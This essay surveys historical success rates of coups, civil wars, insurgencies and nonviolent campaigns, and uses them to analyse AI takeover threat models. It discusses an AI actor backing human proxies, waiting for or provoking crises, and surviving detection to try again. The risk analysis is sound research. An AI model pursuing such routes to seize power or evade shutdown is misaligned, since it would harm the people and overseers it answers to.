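# How often revolutions and insurgencies seize power, and what the record implies for AI

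## What a base rate for seizures of power measures, and why arguments about AI use it

To seize power is to take control of a state, or of part of its territory, outside the state's legal procedures. Army officers, guerrilla bands, political parties and crowds have all attempted it, and researchers count the cases to learn how such attempts usually end. The base rate is the share of past attempts of a given kind that succeeded, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class.

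The career of Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon I's nephew, shows how much the choice of reference class can change a base rate. He tried to take France by force three times. At Strasbourg in 1836 and Boulogne in 1840, he hoped to win over a garrison, but the authorities arrested him within hours. He succeeded in December 1851, when he was already the elected president, with ministers and generals of his own choosing. Counting all three attempts gives one success in three, but someone estimating how often outsiders succeed would exclude the 1851 coup and count no successes in two attempts.

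Datasets sort attempts into kinds. An insurgency is an armed campaign by a non-state group against a government, such as the one Fidel Castro began in Cuba with 82 men in 1956 and won in January 1959. A civil war is an armed conflict between a government and an organised domestic group that passes a dataset's threshold of deaths, so a small insurgency may not count as one. Some civil wars are centre-seeking, meaning that the rebels want to take over the national government, as the Chinese Communists did in 1949. Others are separatist, such as Biafra's failed war to leave Nigeria between 1967 and 1970.

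A maximalist mass campaign tries to remove a national leadership, expel an occupier or secede. It counts as nonviolent if it relies overwhelmingly on protests, strikes and noncooperation by unarmed people, as the crowds in Manila did when they drove out Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove its leader illegally, as Chile's armed forces did in 1973. The term "revolution" is used more loosely, but it usually means that a popular movement overthrows a government and remakes the political order, as in Iran in 1979. The categories overlap. Some historians call the Bolshevik takeover of October 1917 a revolution and others call it a coup, and it led into a civil war, so anyone who adds up cases from several datasets risks counting it more than once.

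### The argument from scarce practice

Some people who study AI risk worry about an AI actor, meaning an AI system, or many copies of one, that pursues power for itself rather than for a human user. No AI actor has seized a state, so the event has no base rate of its own. Human cases are the obvious substitute, and they bear most directly on the following argument for doubting that an AI actor could succeed.

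1. Systems built by deep learning, the method behind current AI, become good at what they have practised, and they need a great many examples.
2. Nobody has a training set of real takeovers.
3. Neither better learning methods nor simulation can make up for that.
4. So a dangerous AI would have to succeed in a situation that it had hardly practised.

Deep learning is sample-inefficient, meaning a network needs far more examples than a person does to reach the same competence. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

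*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Reed mainly disputes the idea that automating AI research would quickly produce an intelligence superior to people at everything, but he applies the argument to misaligned systems too. He infers that AI abilities depend on practice because they are so uneven. For example, models that outscore law graduates on the bar exam are nowhere near practising law. He also notes that companies build training exercises one at a time, with an engineer spending a week on a single observed failure. This evidence is suggestive at best. Reed allows that training might carry over to new tasks better than he thinks, but he doubts it because he thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

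Reed's case about missing data is stronger. He argues that for most tasks, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Seizing power seems to clearly fit the general rule. Libraries hold thousands of biographies of revolutionaries, but Reed doubts that even perfect prediction of a political biography would teach a model to become president. Even a complete record of every coup and rebellion would be a tiny dataset by the standards of deep learning.

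Making models bigger would not reduce their need for data enough. *The data black hole at the center of AI* calculates, using one standard set of scaling constants, that even unlimited size would cut the data needed only about tenfold. The AI companies hope that automated researchers will find an algorithm that needs less data, and the essay leaves open whether they can. Reed responds that greater efficiency would not help where the relevant data does not exist.

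Reed is also sceptical of simulation, partly because a system shut in a datacentre cannot easily measure whether it is improving. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, even though software is easy to grade. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act, so a simulator cannot include preferences that voters or customers have not yet revealed. When Reed plays a twelve-hour strategy board game, his elaborate plans stop resembling the actual game within about five minutes, and he expects a self-improved AI that breaks out of its datacentre to fare much the same.

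The argument has two weaknesses. First, an AI system can practise parts of a takeover even though there are few complete ones to learn from, and a system that writes code and talks to people all day is practising some of those parts. Second, the argument loses force over time. Reed thinks the missing data will come from deploying AI throughout the economy, so an AI actor that appeared after years of wide deployment would be much less of a novice than one that had never been used outside the laboratory.

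### Two opposite uses of the human record

If lack of practice is the obstacle, it makes sense to look at people who seized power without much of it. The record supports two replies with opposite implications.

One argument starts from people who succeeded in seizing power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on whether an AI could gain power by influencing people, cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte to argue that since humans have taken over large states, a more capable AI could do so by backing human proxies. Such cases can also answer the objection that an AI would have too little practice at seizing power to succeed. Lenin had never governed anything before October 1917. Castro was a lawyer whose first armed attack, on the Moncada barracks in 1953, landed him in prison. Neither had practised seizing power many times, so lack of practice cannot be an absolute bar.

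This reply is weaker than it seems. Lenin had spent more than two decades in underground politics and had seen the revolution of 1905 fail, and Napoleon had commanded armies, so both had practised many parts of seizing power. More importantly, both were people, and the argument being challenged holds that networks learn far less from each example than people do. A person's success after little practice is therefore poor evidence of what a network could do with as little. Anyone who relies on such cases has to show either that an AI actor would have practised the relevant parts or that it would learn from new experience about as quickly as a person.

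*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers some evidence of AI persuasion, citing people who, after long involvement with a chatbot, began acting in its interest and against their earlier habits. But the post concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Winning over scattered individuals also falls far short of winning over an army.

The other reply is that human-level ability may not be enough to seize power. Rebels win only a minority of civil wars, and those who lost had human intelligence, human bodies, a native command of the language and usually a lifetime's knowledge of the country. On this reading, an AI actor with roughly human abilities should expect to fail. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's related view that power is something like an efficient market, in which people notice a new tactic, adapt to it and push back. The post also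 grants that most people with ambitions to seize power fail.

Both replies can be correct, because one is about whether a seizure of power is possible and the other is about how probable it is. One success is enough to show that it is possible. Estimating the probability also requires counting the people who tried and failed, and a list of Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon leaves them out.

The same gap affects the post's subtler claim that dictators were not simply lucky. The post argues that a conscious and ruthless appetite for power is rare in the population but much more common among dictators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in 1,000 has this trait, that a country of ten million adults has one dictator, and that there is a one in two chance that he has the trait. Then 10,000 people have the trait, and each of them has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the dictator. That is 500 times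 the chance for an adult picked at random, which is 1 in 10 million, but it is still very small.

The failures by themselves also don't show what the losers lacked. A rebel leader's defeat is much better evidence about the value of intelligence if it came from bad judgement than if it came from a shortage of rifles. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asserts that smarter actors need less luck. That is plausible, but anyone estimating the odds needs to know how much less.

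### One history, several rates

People who agree on every fact can still report different base rates, because they divide the number of successes by different totals. For example, four imaginary countries over 25 years make 100 government-years (one government in office for one year). Five organisations there make ten attempts to seize power, two of which succeed. One organisation wins on its fourth attempt, another wins on its third, and the other three each try once and fail.

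| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 2 of 10 | 20% | How likely is this attempt to work? |
| Per organisation | 2 of 5 | 40% | How likely is this group to win eventually? |
| Per government-year | 2 in 100 | 2% | How likely is a government to fall this way in a given year? |

The 2% is the rate of attempts per government-year (10%) multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed (20%). A low figure per government-year can therefore mean that attempts usually fail or that they are rare. For this reason, the 2% should not be quoted as the chance that an AI actor succeeds once it has tried.

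Repeated attempts account for the gap between 20% and 40%. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 20% per attempt, that is 59% for four attempts and 89% for ten. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on this logic when it proposes that an AI could back a portfolio of human proxies and give more support to those who make progress. But real attempts are not independent, because a government that uncovers one plot starts looking for others, and if the plots share a sponsor, exposing one may expose them all.

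Repeated attempts also give an organisation practice. In the invented region, all five first attempts failed, and both winners had failed before they succeeded. An AI actor whose operators would shut it down for good after one failure should be compared with first attempts. One that could survive detection and try again is more like the organisations that made repeated attempts.

### The estimator's choices

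Using the historical record to estimate an AI actor's chance of seizing power takes five decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. What counts as success. The Paris Commune held the city for about ten weeks in 1871, which is a success if the test is taking control and a failure if the test is keeping it. Hitler's putsch of 1923 collapsed, and ten years later President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor by legal procedure, so a list of coups would show him only as a loser. To the objection that no dictator ever had complete control, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that twentieth-century dictators could order whatever military infrastructure they needed, and that an AI would need no more than that.

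2. What counts as an attempt. A dataset might start counting at the first meeting, the first shot or the thousandth death. Later starting points usually raise the success rate, because the weakest groups have already dropped out. An AI actor that its operators stop while it is still gathering money has made an attempt on one definition and not on another, and the historical rate has to use a matching definition.

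3. Which attempts are missing. Victories are hard to overlook, whereas many failed groups go unrecorded, so a rate taken straight from a dataset is likely to be too high.

4. What raises or lowers the odds. An average over all attempts mixes stable states with collapsing ones. Lenin failed for years until a world war gave him an opening, and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could wait in the same way, or help to bring a crisis about. For an actor that patient, the better comparison is attempts made during crises. The estimator then has to allow separately for the chance that no suitable crisis comes, or that a rival exploits it first.

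5. How far the result transfers to an AI. The fit depends on the route. If an AI actor works by backing human politicians or officers, each of them faces roughly the odds that such people have always faced, adjusted for whatever money, advice and selection the AI adds. If it acts without human proxies, the human rate is only an analogy, and the estimator has to adjust it for whatever the AI has that rebels lacked, and for whatever rebels had that it lacks, practice among them.

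## How often armed rebels win civil wars

Rebels who fight a civil war for control of a national government win about a quarter of the time, according to *Civil war termination*, a draft paper by the Stanford political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2008), who worked out how each civil war on a standard list had ended. Other researchers put the share of rebel victories since 1945 as low as 10% or as high as a third. The estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree about which conflicts count as civil wars, when a war is over, and how much rebels must gain to have won, rather than about what happened in particular wars. Using one of these figures as a base rate therefore means accepting the definitions behind it.

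### How researchers decide that a war has ended

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group, keeps the most widely used records of armed conflict. *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) gives its rules for when a conflict ends. UCDP records an armed conflict in any calendar year when fighting between a government and an organised opponent, over who governs or over territory, causes at least 25 battle deaths. Consecutive years that meet this threshold form one episode, which ends in the first year that falls below it. If deaths later return to 25 or more, a new episode begins. A rebellion that killed 30 people in one year, 20 in the next and 30 in the third would therefore count as two episodes, each with its own ending.

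Every ending falls under one of six outcomes:

- **Peace agreement:** the main parties accept a deal on all or a central part of what they were fighting over.
- **Ceasefire:** they agree to stop fighting without settling the dispute.
- **Government victory:** the government comprehensively defeats the rebels, or the rebels capitulate.
- **Rebel victory:** the rebels oust the government or comprehensively defeat it.
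- **Low activity:** the conflict goes on, but kills fewer than 25 people a year.
- **Actor ceases to exist:** one side dissolves or becomes a different organisation, as when several Salvadoran rebel groups formed an alliance in 1981.

"Low activity" is the hardest of these to interpret, because UCDP doesn't record why the killing dropped. Kreutz notes that the army may have nearly defeated the rebels, or the rebels may have turned to nonviolent methods, explored talks, reorganised or started fighting each other. Coders look only at the last active year and the first inactive one, so later events don't change the recorded outcome. For example, UCDP gives the GIA, an Algerian rebel group, a low-activity ending in 2003. It carried out occasional attacks for two more years, and by 2010 its remaining members had joined another organisation that was still fighting.

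In *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), a briefing paper for the German development institute now called IDOS, Kreutz counted 357 civil-war endings between 1946 and 2012. The largest group, 146 (41%), had no clear outcome. The government or the rebels won 124 (35%), while 45 ended in ceasefires and 42 in peace agreements.

Kreutz also measured how long peace lasted, which gives a rough idea of how many of the 146 were undeclared rebel defeats. Only 31% of the unclear endings were followed by ten years of peace, compared with 61% of victories. So about two-thirds of the unclear endings were pauses in the fighting, and probably no more than a third were undeclared government victories. This upper limit is rough, because an army can destroy one rebel group and then face a new one over the same grievance.

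Unclear endings have also become the norm, rising from around 20% of endings in the 1970s to nearly 70% in the 2010s, according to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars*. Over the same period, decisive victories fell from 49% to 9%, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2025* (2025). Security Management's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* reports that the share of peace agreements also fell, from 23% to 4%. The 9% covers victories by either side, so rebels won fewer than one in ten of the conflicts that ended in the 2010s. Governments also won less often, so the decline does not show that armies got better at defeating rebels.

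The counts above come from earlier editions of UCDP's termination dataset. The current edition, version 4-2024, matches conflict data that run through 2024.

### Why estimates run from 10% to a third

Young and Florea (2025) collect competing estimates in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*. Phayal, Mason and Gurses find that rebels won about 10% of civil wars since 1945, and UCDP's data give a similar figure. The Correlates of War dataset implies 21%, and Martin reports up to one-third. Young and Florea attribute the variation to different concepts of rebel victory, but the choice of denominator and the threshold for counting a conflict as a civil war probably matter at least as much.

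The rebels' win rate depends on which endings are counted. Kreutz lists 357 endings, including 124 victories that he doesn't divide by side. If rebels won 10% of all the endings, they won about 36. Leaving out the 146 unclear endings raises their win rate to 36 of 211, or 17%, and counting only the victories raises it to 36 of 124, or 29%. These rates span most of the published range.

A higher death threshold also raises the rate. *Ending Civil Wars* (Toft 2010) counts only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and in which the stronger side suffered at least 5% of the casualties. The second rule excludes massacres and rebels who could barely hurt the army. Rebels won 33 of the 117 finished wars, or 28%. The list includes ten colonial wars, which some researchers leave out. Even if rebels won all ten, dropping them would lower the rate to 23 of 107, or 21%, which is still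 twice the UCDP figure.

Researchers also disagree about what rebels must achieve to count as winners. In the 1990s, Armenian separatists drove Azerbaijan's forces out of Nagorno-Karabakh and ran it themselves. Fearon and Laitin code this as a military success for the rebels, but Kreutz's briefing paper cites the region as a frozen conflict. Separatists can hold territory for decades without the government conceding it, so a rule that requires the government's defeat will exclude many of their successes.

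UCDP's low threshold also includes events that people would not normally call civil wars. The codebook's example of a rebel victory is Romania in December 1989, when the National Salvation Front ousted Nicolae Ceaușescu. Kreutz's briefing paper mentions coup attempts among the short conflicts that end in victory.

The higher estimates are for groups that can sustain a war against an army, so they would apply to an AI actor only if it had shown it could do the same. Even the 10% estimate excludes groups that never cause 25 deaths in a year.

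### Recalculating the 24%

Fearon and Laitin's draft is the most useful source for anyone who wants to change the assumptions, because it gives all the counts. They took their wars from the Political Instability Task Force, a research project that lists civil wars since 1955, and classified each one more by who ended up controlling the government or the region than by whether the parties signed an agreement. For example, they class Guatemala's civil war as a government victory, because the army had almost crushed the guerrillas, who received only minor concessions. Most researchers say that war ended in a negotiated settlement.

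The list has 83 centre-seeking wars, 13 of which were still going on. The other 70 ended as follows:

- Governments won 31 by military force.
- Governments won another 9 in substance but made some political concessions.
- Power-sharing ended 9.
- Foreign forces ended or suppressed 4.
- Rebels took power by force in 17.

Separatists fought 58 wars, 10 of them unfinished. Governments crushed the rebels in 23 of the 48 finished wars and gave minor concessions in 6. In 11, the rebels fought to a stalemate and negotiated significant autonomy. They won de facto autonomy by force in the remaining 8.

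| Counting rule | Calculation | Rebel success |
|---|---|---|
| Finished centre-seeking wars | 17 of 70 | 24% |
| Ongoing wars added as failures | 17 of 83 | 20% |
| Ongoing wars added as successes | 30 of 83 | 36% |
| Finished wars, power-sharing counted as success | 26 of 70 | 37% |
| Power-sharing as success, ongoing wars as failures | 26 of 83 | 31% |
| Finished separatist wars, autonomy won by force | 8 of 48 | 17% |
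| Finished separatist wars, negotiated autonomy included | 19 of 48 | 40% |
| All finished wars, success by force only | 25 of 118 | 21% |

Centre-seeking rebels won between 20% and 36% of the time, depending on how ongoing wars are counted. The lower end is more plausible because most of the rebels still fighting had passed the point by which rebels usually win. Their wars had already lasted a median of 14 years, while rebels who won outright took a median of 4.

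Rebels won in some of the 13 unfinished wars. The Task Force lists Afghanistan as a single war from 1992, which includes the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 1996 and their removal in 2001. They took the city again in 2021. The entry for Congo-Kinshasa, also dated from 1992, includes Laurent Kabila's overthrow of President Mobutu in 1997. If success means taking the capital at some point, adding these two wars to the 17 gives at least 19 of 83, or 23%. The list can also miss a victory by ending a war too early. It says Liberia's war ended in 1993 through foreign intervention. Fearon and Laitin think it ended in 1997, when the rebel leader Charles Taylor won an election after credibly threatening more war if he lost. Counting Liberia as a rebel victory, with no other changes, would make the original rate 18 of 70, or 26%.

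Whether to count power-sharing as a rebel win depends on what the rebels want. Fearon and Laitin suggest that it may give them more power and better policy than they had before the war. They also say it is rare because neither side can trust the other with a share of the state. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, while Fearon and Laitin count only 13% of centre-seeking wars as ending in power-sharing. Some of the difference presumably comes from cases like Guatemala, where the two sides reached a settlement but shared little power.

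At least three of the nine power-sharing deals gave way to control by one side. Former rebels took control in Laos and Zimbabwe, and the incumbent, Hun Sen, did in Cambodia. For an AI actor that wanted sole control, a share of power should therefore count as neither a win nor a defeat.

Fearon and Laitin don't give the number of government-years, so calculating a rate per government-year requires an estimate. The Institute for Economics & Peace now ranks 163 states and territories. If that many had existed throughout 1955 to 2007, there would have been about 8,600 government-years. There were far fewer states before decolonisation, and an average of 100 would give 5,300. On those figures, rebels overthrew a government through civil war in 0.2% to 0.3% of government-years, or about one government in every 300 to 500 each year. The rate is so low because centre-seeking wars are rare. The list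 has 83 of them, or 1 to 1.6 for every 100 government-years.

The rates in the table are per war, and a war can involve several rebel groups. When rebels win, usually only one group or coalition takes power, and its rivals lose along with the government. If each of the 83 centre-seeking wars had involved two rebel groups, and one group had taken power in each of the 17 rebel victories, the rate per group would be 17 of 166, or 10%. The difference between the two rates would matter more today, because the average number of pairs of opposing armed actors per conflict has almost doubled, according to Vision of Humanity. An AI actor competing with other rebels, or with other AI actors, would face the lower, per-group rate.

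Fearon and Laitin think a one-in-four chance of winning is reasonably good for such a large prize. They add that the figure covers only rebellions that became civil wars, and that the success rate for all would-be rebels is surely much lower.

### Why insurgency datasets give rebels better odds

Studies of insurgencies tend to report higher rates of rebel success than studies of civil wars in general. The longest series, from Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won 81% of those fought before the end of the First World War and 40% of those fought afterwards.

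Many of the wars that governments failed to win were draws, so it would be wrong to infer from Lyall and Wilson's data that rebels now win 60% of the time. The two periods also contain different kinds of war. Many of the nineteenth-century cases were resistance to colonial conquest, in which an industrial power fought people with few modern weapons. The series is good evidence that the odds can change a great deal over a century, so a single rate for all of modern history is hard to defend.

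Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, cover more recent insurgencies. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010) examined 89. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were ongoing. Insurgents won 36% of the finished cases, or 29% if the ongoing ones count as failures. *Paths to Victory* (Paul and colleagues 2013) examined 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. It set aside 12, including some wars over the end of colonial rule, and compared the other 59. Governments won 28 of those and lost 31, a success rate of 53% for the insurgents.

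The increase from 36% to 53% comes at least partly from how mixed outcomes are counted. *Paths to Victory* assigns each core case to one side, so rebels who won large concessions without taking power can count as winners. Similarly, in Fearon and Laitin's separatist wars, counting negotiated autonomy as well as autonomy won by force raises the rebels' success rate from 17% to 40%.

Selection also helps explain the gap between the RAND figures and UCDP's 10%. An insurgency usually enters studies like these because it lasted long enough and killed enough people for scholars to write about it. A rate near 50% would apply to an AI actor only if that actor had already sustained a serious insurgency and substantial concessions counted as success.

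Insurgency datasets may also be a poor guide to recent wars. Balcells and Kalyvas, in *Does Warfare Matter*, report that most Cold War civil wars were irregular, with weak rebels fighting a stronger army as guerrillas. After the Cold War, most were either conventional wars or fights between two lightly armed sides. A sample of guerrilla wars therefore overrepresents the decades when the superpowers were arming both governments and rebels.

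### How long rebel victories last

Rebels who win seem to stay in control fairly well. Toft checked how often civil war recurred after each kind of ending:

| How the war ended | Wars that recurred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 2 of 33 | 6% |
| Government victory | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 5 of 23 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 4 of 13 | 31% |

She also ran a regression that controls for the death toll and whether the war was about identity or territory. In that model, a rebel victory lowers the chance of another war by about 11 percentage points compared with all other endings.

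The difference in durability between rebel and government victories rests on very few cases. Ten of the 81 wars that ended in victory recurred. If both kinds of victory were equally durable, chance would still place two or fewer of the ten recurrences after rebel victories about one time in seven. Victories as a group do look more durable than settlements, but the evidence that rebel victories last longer than government victories is much weaker.

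Toft's rules also make victories look more stable than they are. She counts a war as over only after five years without violence, so a victory that collapsed into fighting within that time would not be counted as a victory. Kreutz's briefing paper, which uses the 25-death threshold, finds that 39% of victories did not lead to ten years of peace. Toft's corresponding figure for recurrence after a victory is 12%. Kreutz combines rebel and government victories, so his figure doesn't show which were more stable.

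Neither measure quite shows whether the winners kept power, because a government can fall to a coup or an invasion without another civil war, and it can also survive years of fighting. Young and Florea argue that rebel victories differ too much to treat as one outcome. They classify victories by how much of a threat the defeated regime still poses, how much the victory depended on outsiders, and how divided the rebels are.

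Their main example is the Central African Republic. François Bozizé seized power there as a rebel leader in 2003. A rebel coalition called Séléka launched an offensive in late 2012 and drove him out in March 2013. Its leader became president but resigned within a year, and Bozizé took charge of a new rebel alliance in 2021. A dataset of victories could count two rebel successes in ten years, even though neither produced a secure government.

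Separatists can also lose the territory they gain. They held Nagorno-Karabakh for about three decades before Azerbaijan retook it in 2023. Fearon and Laitin's 8 separatist successes are therefore cases of taking territory, and we would need a separate estimate of how often separatists keep it.

### Rebel victories since the older datasets closed

Rebels have continued to overthrow governments since Fearon and Laitin compiled their figures. Libyan rebels defeated Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 with NATO air support, and Séléka rebels took the capital of the Central African Republic two years later. The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021, nine days after taking their first provincial capital of that offensive. In Syria, a coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive on 27 November 2024 and held Damascus by 8 December. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute,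 describes the collapse of Bashar al-Assad's government as unexpected and rapid.

Those four victories between 2008 and 2024 give a rate of about 0.14% per government-year if there were 163 governments throughout, somewhat below the 0.2% for Fearon and Laitin's period using the same denominator. Two more cases are arguable. The Houthis took Yemen's capital in 2014 but not the whole country, and the forces that removed Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire in 2011 were fighting for the internationally recognised winner of an election. Including both raises the rate to about 0.22%. Outright victories have become a much smaller share of conflict endings, but it is far from clear that governments now fall to rebels less often.

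The two figures are compatible because there are now so many conflicts. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2025) counts 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since 1946. Some were wars between states, and rebels took over the national government that year in only one, the war in Syria. A rebellion is very unlikely to win in any given year, even if it has a reasonable chance of winning eventually.

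Afghanistan and Syria also show that rebels can win late in a war. Kreutz's briefing paper found only nine victories in conflicts that had lasted five years or more, and concluded that long civil wars rarely end by military means. But the Taliban won twenty years after losing power, and the Syrian rebels won in the war's fourteenth year. Syria's front lines had barely moved since a ceasefire in March 2020, so anyone coding the war in mid-2024 would have recorded a stalemate. Rebels who survive a stalemate can still take advantage of a sudden change in their opponent's position. Counting every unfinished war as a failure therefore gives a success rate that is somewhat too low, particularly for an actor that could survive for decades.

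## How often mass campaigns succeed, with and without violence

In the dataset that researchers cite most, about half of the nonviolent mass campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019 removed a government or won independence, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Since 2010, only about a third of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded. Critics also doubt that nonviolence caused the difference in success rates.

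### What counts as a campaign and as a success

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011) compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, using the first version of the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset.

NAVCO covers only maximalist campaigns. Coders class each one as violent or nonviolent by its main method, so a few riots don't make a campaign violent.

A campaign counts as a success if it overthrows the government or wins territorial independence within a year of its peak. Coders have to judge both when the campaign peaked and whether it caused the outcome. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, had nearly ten million members in 1981 but did not lead a government until 1989. It would count as a failure if coders dated its peak to 1981, but as a success if they dated it to the late 1980s. The cause can also be unclear, since a president who resigns after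 months of protest may have left because of the crowds, because the economy was collapsing or because the army told him to.

A campaign can count as a success in NAVCO even if the campaigners don't take power themselves. In April 2019, after months of protest, Sudan's generals removed President Omar al-Bashir and replaced him with a military council. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) cites his fall as one of the dramatic results of that year's uprisings. NAVCO's rates therefore measure how often governments fall or lose territory, and campaigners end up governing less often than that. If an AI actor stirred up a successful uprising, someone else could still take power.

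### The success rates and their decline

In a 2008 article that preceded the book, Stephan and Chenoweth reported that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Chenoweth's 2020 update covers 628 campaigns, of which 325 were nonviolent and 303 violent. The 565 that had ended by then turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
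| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The 26% success rate for violent campaigns is close to Fearon and Laitin's 24% for centre-seeking civil wars. Counting limited successes as wins would raise NAVCO's rates to 67% for nonviolent campaigns and 38% for violent ones.

These rates leave out 63 unfinished campaigns. In the worst case for nonviolence, where all 63 are nonviolent and fail, the nonviolent success rate would fall to about 41%. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (McClennen, Popovic and Wright, 2022) puts the rate lower still, at less than 40% since the early twentieth century, and reports that more than half of the campaigns since 1974 have failed. Unfinished campaigns alone can't explain the difference, so the paper presumably uses another list of campaigns or a stricter test of success. Popovic runs an organisation that promotes nonviolent action,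 so he has little reason to understate its record.

Both kinds of campaign have become less successful in recent years. Chenoweth finds that nonviolent success rates stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, less than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) dates the decline from 2001, using a version of NAVCO that tracks 389 campaigns year by year between 1945 and 2013. Nonviolent campaigns went from succeeding twice as often as violent ones to four times as often, but only because the success rate of violent campaigns fell by a larger proportion.

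Chenoweth considers several explanations for the decline. Some governments have survived repeated challenges, and others have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they build broad support. The United States has also put less pressure on other governments over human rights. Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements matter more, particularly their smaller size and reliance on demonstrations instead of strikes. If that is right, the success rate could recover, but if it fell mainly because governments learned how to defeat mass movements, the rate in the 1990s is a poor guide to the future.

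The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group that Chenoweth works with, puts the defeat rate for mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 at about 90%. That implies a success rate far below 34%, so the two figures can't describe the same cases. Movements for democracy are a narrower group than all nonviolent maximalist campaigns, and the lab may define defeat differently. The 34% is the safer starting point because Chenoweth bases it on a defined set of campaigns and a stated rule for success.

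The latest version of NAVCO covers 627 mass mobilisations from 1900 to 2021, according to the Ash Center's *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Ninth Session)*. That is one fewer than Chenoweth counted up to 2019, so some older entries were probably dropped or merged. The Ash Center also describes the dataset as excluding maximalist campaigns, presumably by mistake. Because the data end in 2021, they can't provide a success rate for the 2020s, and they omit the uprisings that have removed several governments since then.

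More campaigns can offset a lower success rate per campaign, so governments don't necessarily fall less often. Protesters launched 96 nonviolent maximalist campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before. At the success rate since 2010, at most about 33 of the 96 would have succeeded. Across 163 governments over ten years, that is up to 2% of government-years. Rebels overthrew governments in only about 0.14% to 0.22% of government-years between 2008 and 2024. Even if the true figure for nonviolent campaigns were half the maximum, they would still succeed several times as often as armed rebellions.

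### Whether nonviolence explains the gap

The most serious objection to the comparison is that movements choose their methods, and those that choose nonviolence may be the ones that were likely to win anyway. Dahl, Gates and colleagues, in *Accounting for Numbers*, set out a formal version of this argument:

1. Every movement has a potential audience, and the size of that audience limits how many people it can mobilise.
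2. Under either method, a movement gains power as more people take part. For any given number of people, the model assumes that violence is more effective. A Greek terrorist group with about 20 active members did measurable damage to foreign investment and tourism, whereas 20 marchers would have achieved little.
3. Nonviolent movements can mobilise a larger share of their audience, because protesters need little training and can keep their jobs.
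4. A movement with a large audience therefore does better with nonviolence, since the extra people make up for the weaker method. A movement with a small audience does better with violence.

The data fit the model. Nonviolent campaigns are more common in urbanised non-democracies, where crowds are easier to gather, and ethnic movements are more likely to choose nonviolence the larger their group is. Movements also tend to keep their first method, and fewer than 10% of campaigns in independent states switched.

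This kind of selection could in principle explain the whole gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all causes are popular and win 60% of the time, while the other half are unpopular and win 20% of the time, whatever method they use. Suppose also that 80% of the popular causes choose nonviolence and 80% of the unpopular ones choose violence. Nonviolent campaigns would then win 52% of the time and violent campaigns 28%, close to the rates in NAVCO, even though the method made no difference.

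Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns don't emerge or win only against weak governments. They still do better than violent ones after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity. But Dahl and colleagues' objection mostly survives, because those controls measure the government's strength and the objection is about the size of the movement's audience. If they are right, an actor with few natural supporters can't match the success rate of nonviolent campaigns just by adopting nonviolent methods.

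Another complaint is that many of the campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots. The political scientist Alexei Anisin made this point in a 2020 critique, where he also charged that NAVCO omits failed nonviolent revolutions and successful violent ones. In *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (2021), Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin dispute some of his assessments but agree that he raises issues researchers should take more seriously. NAVCO's researchers have since begun recording how much violence occurs at the edges of each campaign. Chenoweth and Shay report that such violence has become more common in nonviolent campaigns.

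Some researchers avoid the problem by separating armed campaigns from unarmed ones. Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Semichev (2024) do this for 228 episodes since 2000 in *Codebook for Revolutions Dataset*, and refer readers to an article by Kadivar and Ketchley on "unarmed collective violence". Their unarmed category includes crowds that throw stones and Molotov cocktails. NAVCO's 51% is likewise best read as the success rate of campaigns that fought mostly without weapons, not all of which were strictly peaceful.

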